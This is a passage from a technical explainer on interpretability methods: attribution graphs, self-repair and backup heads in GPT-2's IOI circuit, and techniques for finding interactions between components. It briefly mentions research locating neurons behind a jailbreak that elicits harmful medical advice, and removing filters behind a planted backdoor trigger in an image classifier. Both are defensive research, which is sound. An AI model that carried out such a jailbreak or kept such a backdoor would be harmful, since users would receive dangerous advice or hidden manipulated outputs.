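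Neither score measures whether the graph explains attention. In the toy example, the output gets all its input from the value on "Sally", so both scores could be 1 even though the graph has no edge for the query or key feature. A graph with high scores can therefore still miss the most important part of the computation.

A transcoder can also reproduce the MLPs' outputs accurately while using different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the penalty for active features encouraged the transcoder to replace a computation with several steps with a sum of single-step ones that gave the same output. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in their research model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers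 in single-layer transcoders, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides the reinforcement if the original model works that way.

By default, the graphs also show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features, so an answer may depend on a suppressed feature that the graph omits. Ameisen and colleagues found these suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

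### Automated reading

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers sort features with similar roles into groups called *supernodes*, which can take one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to do this for 3 to 61 cents per graph. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 cases. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer.

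Patel and colleagues treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, used another language model to select ten for human review, and found two of them interesting. One prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma-2-2B continued it with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had planned ahead. Their method groups features by description and ignores the edges between them, and its labels were too coarse to recover the known steps of arithmetic.

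In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons by which input tokens activate them and which outputs they promote, then have language models describe each group and score the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that elicits harmful medical advice. They compute attributions with RelP, which holds attention weights constant, so any neuron that affects the advice only by redirecting attention would fall below the threshold for inclusion.

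## Why can removing an important component change so little?

Removing an important component can change the output very little because later components respond to the removal. Some take over the removed component's function, and others that had been counteracting its effect stop doing so. Researchers call this *self-repair*. An attribution graph can't reveal it, because the graph describes what each component did in a single undisturbed run. Researchers first found self-repair in the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which remains the best-documented case.

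### The groups of heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven groups. The table describes what each group does on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark "went" as the word that followed "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
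| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names, especially when the name movers are missing |

To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated the output each would produce if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

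Most groups contained several heads that did the same thing, so the researchers suspected they had missed some copies. When they ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and found other heads writing the answer. They kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

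A faithfulness test, which compares a circuit's output with the full model's, would not have revealed the backup heads. A 13-head circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit that included them, which was off by 0.46.

### What removing the name movers costs

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the effects of removing these heads by setting their outputs to zero. The original logit difference was 2.57.

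| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The paper reports that a random set of the same size is approximately additive, but gives no figure. The name movers alone also look additive, since 0.28 is close to 0.30, and the backups look roughly additive too. The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the two groups, which is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$, or more than half of the joint effect. Someone who looked for interactions only among the name movers would have concluded that there were none.

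The direct contributions to the logit difference show how the model compensates.

| Source | Before removal | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Total, including MLPs and embeddings | 2.57 | 2.29 |

If nothing else had changed, the logit difference would have fallen to about 0.05. Self-repair therefore made up for about 89% of the lost contribution. The eight documented backup heads gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads together gained 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the repair.

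To test whether the backups' response mattered, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, only about half of what the backups had gained. Other components probably compensated for the frozen backups as well.

The backups respond gradually. When the researchers reduced the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backups' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. The backups' direct contribution roughly tripled under full removal, so most of that increase must come from a change in the content of their outputs rather than their size.

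### What single-head scores would have shown

Single-head ablation reveals little about this backup behavior. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much removing each one changed the output, and none of the eight backups was in the top 20.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head in both directions, using 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt had three new names. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0. The mediated interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

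| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Mediated interaction | Noising rank (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 | 10 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 2 |
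| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | 144 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | −0.828 | 0.021 | 143 |

The name movers have large denoising effects, which the rest of the network mostly cancels in the clean run. The most misleading case is L9H6, which has the second-largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but noising it improves the model's answer. A researcher who used only noising would probably classify it as harmful, because it ranks just above the two negative name movers on that measure.

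The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads have the opposite pattern, as expected for heads that depend on a repeated name.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a third pattern, in which the negative name movers have a negative denoising effect and a positive interaction. Only L10H7 shows this clearly, because L11H10's interaction is tiny.

L10H7 also shows that a positive cross-interaction doesn't always indicate a backup. Ablating the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves the harm L10H7 does, changing L10H7's noising effect from −1.25 to −0.62. The resulting cross-interaction of +0.63 means that L10H7 depends on L8H6 for part of its harmful effect.

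Heads outside the circuit interact with it too. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but *raises* it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because those heads then push the output towards the wrong name.

That drop of 1.44 is also the circuit's faithfulness gap, which Wang and colleagues measured as 0.46. They replaced outputs with averages rather than values from one corrupted prompt, and they kept each circuit head only at the token positions where it has a known function. Either difference could have changed the result.

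### Backups that barely respond

If the backups replace the name movers, each backup should matter more when the name movers are missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising each backup twice, once with the name movers intact and once with all three name movers ablated.

| Backup | Behaviour | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers ablated | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
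| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.097 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.260 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.066 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.028 |
| L11H2 | Favours the repeated name | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.596 |

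Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers barely respond. The largest response comes from L11H2, which normally favours the wrong name.

How the backups were selected may explain much of this apparent contradiction with the original discovery. Wang and colleagues chose heads with a large direct effect *after* the knockout, without requiring that the effect had grown, so a head that was already writing the answer could qualify. L10H10 and L10H1 may be weaker name movers that are always active.

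The two studies also measured different effects. Path patching measures what a head writes directly to the output, while noising includes the response of later heads. A backup head could write more of the answer after the knockout, yet removing it might hurt performance no more than before, because other backups would compensate.

The type of ablation could also matter. Setting a name mover's output to zero removes every signal it sends. Replacing the output with its average removes the particular name but, as Wang and colleagues note, preserves the information that the head is outputting a name. Replacing it with the head's output on the corrupted prompt substitutes an unrelated name. If backups respond to a general sign that some name has been copied, they might stay partly inactive in the last two cases. However, Wang and colleagues discovered the backups using averages, which is evidence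 against this explanation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides further evidence that the ablation type is not the main explanation. It ranked heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed, and the backups ranked high whether the ablation used zeros, averages or randomly drawn values. But it measured effects over the whole vocabulary, and for every backup, less than 1% of the measured effect was along the difference between the two names. A head's effect could therefore grow substantially on this measure while hardly changing the logit difference that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

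### Copy suppression

The negative name movers contribute to self-repair by doing less of what they normally do. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly prevents the model from repeating words:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
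3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of L10H7's behaviour this explains by deleting everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' own logits. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

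On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads suppress it. Ablating the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the negative heads lower the "Mary" logit by less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's direct contribution before and after this ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. Applied to the figures from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, 39% would be about 0.89, or most of the 1.17 gained by heads outside the backup group. The two studies used different procedures, so the comparison is rough.

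Copy suppression may also explain part of L9H9's large interaction. Denoising inserts the head's clean output, which favours "Mary", into a run on a prompt with three other names. The negative heads then have no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so they can't suppress it in the usual way.

Backups attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Most backups hardly responded, so they must be controlled by some other part of the output, which the researchers didn't identify.

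Self-repair can also preserve harmful effects. Removing L10H7 makes the model predict repeated words more strongly, and L11H10 suppresses them more. Ablating L10H7 alone can therefore lead one to underestimate how much copy suppression the model does.

### Erasure and normalisation

Work on other models found self-repair well beyond the IOI task. McGrath and colleagues named it the *Hydra effect* in 2023, after ablating whole layers on a dataset of factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads on general text, in models up to Llama-7B. They define the amount of self-repair as

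$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

One cause is that later MLPs erase part of what earlier components write, as McGrath and colleagues found. The erasing heads in GELU-4L do much the same. Ablating a component also removes the erasure of its output, so the logit falls by less than the component's direct effect.

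Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often do much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On over 40% of those tokens, a single neuron in the last MLP, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of the head's effect. But the neurons involved vary between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested, so one can't simply list the repair neurons and remove them too.

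Normalisation is another cause. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining contributions to the logits. Suppose the head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 15. Removing it would leave 14.5, but if normalisation enlarges everything by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. The logit then falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

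Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The rescaling depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of the tokens tested when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used its average output and 100% when they used zeros. They therefore recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

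Rescaling at the output can't explain much of the repair on the IOI task, because the name movers supply almost the entire logit difference. Without them, only about 0.05 would be left for rescaling to enlarge. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also held the normalisation scales fixed throughout the model, and the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much.

### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 might learn backups because of *dropout*, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Dropout can't be the only cause, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues note were trained without it.

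Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that many heads do whatever earlier heads have left undone. In their account, an earlier component signals that the model should copy a name. The first head able to copy it does so and signals that the name has been copied, and later heads copy it only if that hasn't happened. As evidence, they found that the IOI backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, and that these heads started copying names on the IOI task when given the input that the name movers normally receive.

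This account probably doesn't apply to every head. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. They also warn that some apparent repair may be a side effect of putting the model in a state that no real input would produce. Rescaling is an example, since it requires no learned backup.

### How reliable self-repair is

Self-repair is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a repaired head still had a small but noticeable effect on average. They argue that self-repair therefore does limited harm to circuit discovery, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and should still stand out when their measured effects are partly reduced. L9H6 is a clear exception, since the model more than compensates for its removal.

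Self-repair also varies widely between tokens. For the same head in Pythia-410M, the model sometimes compensated for almost none of the loss and at other times overcompensated. A head's average self-repair therefore can't be used to reliably correct its ablation score on a particular prompt.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* looked for similar effects in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with the ten heads whose effects grew most after those four were gone. On repeated sequences of random tokens, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four heads with ten random ones.

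These results are weaker evidence of self-repair than those from IOI, because removing ten heads that already matter in the intact model would also do more damage than removing ten random heads. In three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the ten heads by their single-ablation effects did more damage still. The largest ratio, 22.5, was for Qwen2.5-7B, where choosing by single-ablation effects gave only 3.2. But a gradient-based score from the intact model gave 22.4, so at least one ordinary method could find the heads that mattered there.

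## Can the interactions that matter be found without testing every combination?

Methods can often find the interactions that matter without testing every combination, but each assumes something about where those interactions are. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, on 48 prompts, took 180 seconds. At that rate, testing every pair of heads would take about 26 hours, and testing every triple would take about a year.

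### An additive model of joint ablations

One response is to keep the additive model but fit it to joint ablations, so that the scores reflect what happens when several parts are missing. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression):

1. Set a random 5% or 10% of the model's components to zero and record the output on one example.
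2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with different random subsets.
3. Use linear regression to predict the output from which components are still present.

The predicted output after ablating a set $C$ is $b + \sum_{i \notin C} w_i$, where $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is component $i$'s score. Shah and colleagues mainly studied image classifiers, with individual convolutional filters as the components. The output was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

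For ResNet-18, a small classifier with 2,306 filters, the scores were fitted using 50,000 ablations per example. Their predictions for new random subsets had an average correlation of 0.74 with the actual outputs. This fell only to 0.68 when 15% of the filters were ablated instead of the 10% used for fitting. For the larger ResNet-50, with 22,720 filters and 100,000 ablations, the correlation was 0.65. Scores from ablating one filter at a time reached only 0.34 on the same test. Both sets of scores are additive, so much of the error in the single-filter scores must come from measuring each filter only in the intact model.

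The scores were also good enough to choose sets of filters to remove. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained a classifier with a backdoor, so that a small blue square in an image made it classify the image as "airplane". They used COAR to choose 25 filters, and removing these together raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than 1%.

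A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, and one of 0.65 leaves 58%. Interactions cause only part of this, because the regression also has estimation error. For ResNet-50, it estimates 22,720 scores from 100,000 measurements.

How additive a network looks also depends on how many parts one removes. Suppose each part of a two-part circuit is missing 5% of the time. For an AND circuit, the best additive model gives each part a score of 0.95 and explains 97% of the variance. For an OR circuit, the scores are 0.05 and the model explains only 10%. But both parts of the OR are missing in only one run in 400, so this error would hardly affect the additive model's accuracy on a whole network. A good additive fit over small random ablations is therefore weak evidence that a network has no backups.

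### Decoding a few large interactions

Removing half the parts at a time makes interactions much easier to see. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use such masks to find interactions among as many as 1,000 parts of an input, such as the words of a film review. They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each set $T$ of parts:

$$f(m) = \sum_T F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in T} m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the mask keeps part $i$ and 0 if it removes it. This is a Fourier transform. Each term has a fixed size and changes sign whenever one adds or removes a single member of $T$. The toy circuits have the following terms.

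| Circuit | Constant | Each part alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

If a mask keeps each part with probability one half, the terms are uncorrelated, and the square of each coefficient is its contribution to the variance. An additive model can then explain two thirds of the variance for AND or OR, and none for XOR. The Möbius terms used earlier describe the same function but are correlated, and Kang and colleagues found that estimating them this way amplified noise too much in practice.

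SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that these involve few parts. It finds them without listing the candidates:

1. Choose eight random sets of parts and combine them in all 256 possible ways to make masks. A mask keeps a part if an odd number of the sets in that combination contain it.
2. Run the model on the 256 masks and transform the outputs. The result is 256 numbers, each the sum of many coefficients $F(T)$. With few large coefficients, most of these sums contain at most one.
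3. Repeat the runs with some chosen parts toggled in every mask. This reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if the toggled parts include an odd number of $T$'s members, so the pattern of reversals reveals which parts are in $T$.
4. Do all of this for three different random choices of the eight sets, and use the coefficients found in one to help separate the sums in the others.

For example, if $T$ contains parts 3 and 7, toggling part 3 alone reverses the sign, but toggling both does not. With 1,000 parts, toggling each one separately would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which parts to toggle together, which takes only about 50 repetitions and still works when the outputs are noisy. The total is roughly 38,000 runs, compared with 166 million for testing every triple.

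Kang and colleagues measure how much of the variance in the model's output over new random masks the recovered terms explain. They call this faithfulness, but it is different from the faithfulness of a circuit. SPEX improved it by up to 20% over additive methods on long inputs. In "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX found that the two words act together as a double negative.

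### Using boosted trees instead

Tens of thousands of runs per input are still too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it also assumes that interactions are *hierarchical*. This means that if a group of parts has a large term, most of the slightly smaller groups inside it should have large terms too.

They checked this on 20 examples from film reviews and image captioning. For each of the largest terms, they removed one member of the group at a time and looked for the smaller group among the other large terms, finding it more than 80% of the time on average. However, they found these terms with SPEX, so the check covers only interactions that SPEX can recover.

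ProxySPEX runs the model on completely random masks and fits *gradient boosted trees* to the outputs. Each decision tree uses yes-or-no checks for which parts are present to predict the output, and each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. A tree that checks for part A and then part B can represent an interaction between them. The trees are simple enough that ProxySPEX can calculate their Fourier terms exactly without running the original model again. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

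For an input with 100 parts, ProxySPEX used between 1,300 and 5,300 runs, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. LASSO's plateau is better evidence of interactions than COAR's unexplained variance, because more data would have reduced ordinary estimation error.

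Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They removed random subsets of heads from one group of layers at a time (1–3, 14–16 or 30–32, with 96 heads per group) and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the fitted terms to decide which heads to keep. On new questions, the pruned models were more accurate than both those chosen with LASSO and the best of 5,000 random choices.

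In the later layers, a larger share of the variance came from interactions, especially between heads in the same layer. Heads in one layer can't read each other's output, so their interactions must come from later components, from normalisation or from the output measure. Heads whose effects on the logits add up can still interact when the output measure is accuracy, but this applies at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase. The study never removed heads from two groups together, so it can't show interactions between distant layers.

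ProxySPEX gives the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with ProxySHAP. They use the fact that interaction indices are linear, so that for a model $f$ and fitted trees $g$,

$$I(f) = I(g) + I(f - g).$$

ProxySHAP calculates the first term exactly and estimates the second from the runs it already used to fit the trees. On 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude.

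The correction for the trees' error doesn't always help. For interactions among up to $k$ of $n$ parts, the bound on the correction's variance is proportional to $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues recommend using the correction for fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For triples among 1,000 parts, the second condition would require far more than a million runs. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

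None of the 54 datasets uses attention heads or neurons as the parts, so it is still unclear how well ProxySHAP would work on the components of a language model. In many of the tests on tabular data, the model being explained was itself a set of boosted trees, which may favour ProxySHAP, though it kept its advantage on other kinds of model.

### Starting from a known set of components

Someone who already knows part of a circuit can ask a narrower question, namely what depends on that part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* introduces a method, CoAx, that removes a known set $S$ and looks for components whose effects grow. For every other component $u$, it calculates

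$$\text{score}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - E(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}),$$

where $z_S$ is the vector of logits after removing $S$. $E$ measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. The second term removes the importance that $u$ already had, so a component that matters equally in both states scores 0.

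Removing $S$ brings in every interaction between $u$ and the members of $S$. If $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$ alone, and $\delta_{u|S}$ is the change when $S$ is already missing, then

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}),$$

where the interactions $I$ are Möbius terms calculated from the damage caused by removals. With three name movers in $S$, the sum has seven terms for each candidate, including one that involves all four heads. CoAx measures their sum without separating them, so terms with opposite signs can cancel.

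The paper also proves that ordinary scores can be unable to detect a backup. Let $w$ be the change in the logits that produces the right answer. The main component supplies $w$ when it is present ($q = 1$), and a backup with activation $a_b$ supplies it when the main component is missing ($q = 0$):

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right] w.$$

Now compare the backup with an irrelevant component that appears nowhere in the formula. Let both have an activation of 1.

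1. In the intact model, $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $a_b$. Removing either component changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to either activation is 0.
2. Any score based only on a component's own activation, slope and single-ablation effect must therefore be the same for both.
3. With the main component removed, the bracket equals $a_b$. Removing the backup now loses the answer, while removing the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

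Single ablation and attribution patching therefore cannot find a perfectly dormant backup, even when combined. The real IOI backups are partly active in the intact model, so experiments are needed to determine how well ordinary scores can identify them.

To answer it, the researchers removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Chance is 0.5. AtP\* here is the version that corrects for cancellation between direct and indirect effects.

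| How effects were measured | In the intact model | With name movers removed | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Actual ablation (CoAx in the last column) | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

CoAx reached 0.941, while the best ordinary score reached 0.665. Almost all of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since subtracting two gradient estimates works nearly as well. CoAx needed 283 runs per prompt. Measuring only the pairwise interactions with each name mover took 567 runs and reached 0.927.

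The ranking is weaker at the top, where only four of the eight backups are among the first eight heads and six are among the first 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the ROC-AUC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the first 20. The authors kept subtraction partly because a ratio becomes unstable when the original effect is close to zero, as it is for a dormant backup.

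One can also find these backups without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely their output sizes vary with those of the name movers reached 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name reached 0.96. The proof doesn't exclude either method, because both use more than a component's activation, slope and single-ablation effect. But the first may pick out heads that have different functions, and the second requires knowing what the backups do.

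*Conditional Co-Ablation* also removed CoAx's top eight heads together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the eight documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for random sets of eight heads. The paper describes 0.99 as a close match, which seems generous when the original logit difference is only 2.57. Over the whole output distribution, CoAx's set was clearly closer to the documented result than the random sets.

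The evidence is weaker outside the documented backups. The researchers tested four groups of heads on three prompt templates each, freezing every other head in turn to measure how much it compensated for the loss of the group. The rank correlation between these measurements and CoAx's scores was positive in 11 of 12 cases, but averaged only 0.12.

### Learning which components to patch together

CoAx needs a known set to start from. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which searches for groups of components that have a large effect when patched together. It can also *pin* some later components, holding them at their clean values so that they can't compensate.

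In the IOI circuit, the name movers appeared to matter more than the backups when Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over random choices of later components to pin. The effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Without this averaging, patching the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, which would suggest the opposite.

JuntaLearner gives each head an adjustable number that determines how likely it is to be in the patched set, and trains these numbers $\theta$ to maximise

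$$\mathbb{E}_{M, W \sim \theta}\left[\,Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))\,\right].$$

The second term is the output on the clean prompt when the set $M$ has its corrupted values and the pinned set $W$ has its clean ones. Training works as follows:

1. Add random noise to every head's number and select the $k$ heads with the highest totals.
2. Patch these heads together, pin a random fraction of the later heads (possibly none), and measure how much the logit difference falls.
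3. Use gradients to adjust the numbers so that sets with large effects become more likely.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. In GPT-2 small, $k$ goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.

The large sets can reveal heads that matter only together, such as an OR pair. Once a set contains one of the two, adding the other has a large effect. The smaller sets then help separate the important heads from those that happened to be in the same set.

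The method computes the effect of each set exactly, but it uses a gradient to divide credit among the heads. It then ranks heads mainly by their gradients accumulated over all of training, so the final ranking is still partly a linear approximation, although one made with other heads already patched.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluated the rankings with two measures besides faithfulness. *Kill* measures necessity by dividing the effect of patching the top-ranked heads by the effect of patching all heads. *Net* measures specificity by subtracting the average kill score on other tasks from the kill score on the intended task (capped at 1), with negative scores counted as 0. A head that the model needs for every task would score well on kill but badly on net.

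The experiments covered GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on indirect object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement, addition, induction and keeping track of objects in boxes. The table averages results over all 15 model-task combinations, with more weight on small circuits. With signed scores, heads whose removal improves the answer rank last. Matryoshka Attribution learns a ranking by patching everything outside the circuit.

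| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising one head at a time, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Noising one head at a time, ignoring sign | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Edge attribution patching, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
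| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

JuntaLearner with one setting per model performs almost the same as noising one head at a time. Keeping the signs of the single-head scores improved kill by 0.08, and JuntaLearner improved it by only another 0.01. The tuned results are better, but they use whichever setting scored highest for each case and measure, so they probably overstate how well the method would do on a new task.

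The default settings don't pin anything, even though pinning is central to the paper's argument. Pinning all eligible heads lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved the net score but reduced the kill and faithfulness scores. Starting with large sets, rather than patching single heads throughout training, improved every score in all three models, but each estimated improvement was smaller than its uncertainty (one standard deviation).

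JuntaLearner is faster than noising every head in large models, because its training takes the same number of runs however many heads there are, while noising takes more runs with each added head. On the slowest task in Llama, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for noising. In the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than noising.

### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

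| Method | Main assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| COAR | Effects roughly add over small random ablations | Backups that matter only when another part is missing |
| SPEX | A few small groups account for most of the output | Behaviour that depends on a large group |
| ProxySPEX | As for SPEX, and smaller groups inside an important group also matter | XOR-like interactions |
| CoAx | The starting set is correct | Backups for components outside that set |
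| JuntaLearner | Patching part of an important group already has some effect | Groups with no effect until every member is patched |

XOR is the easiest case for SPEX, which has only one large term to find, but it is harder for ProxySPEX, which relies on boosted decision trees. A decision tree normally begins by splitting on whichever part most improves its predictions. Knowing whether one part of an XOR is present doesn't improve them at all, so this rule doesn't favor that part. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do worse when interactions are few but not hierarchical.

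Backups are easier for ProxySPEX, because the single-part terms of an OR are as large as its pair term, but large groups of backups are still hard to find. Suppose any one of 11 components is enough to produce the answer. The Fourier expansion then has 2,047 terms besides the constant, all equally small, so neither SPEX nor a list of the 200 largest terms could represent it. Random masks that remove half the parts would remove all 11 in only one run out of 2,048. A surrogate that ignored the group would therefore be accurate on almost every test mask, and the usual check would not reveal the omission.

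JuntaLearner has a similar problem at the start of training. A random set of 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads contains both members of a given pair about 1.8% of the time, and almost never contains all of a given group of 11. JuntaLearner can still find a large group if patching only some of its members causes part of the damage, because training can then add the others gradually. This is probably the usual case, since most known backups compensate only partially.

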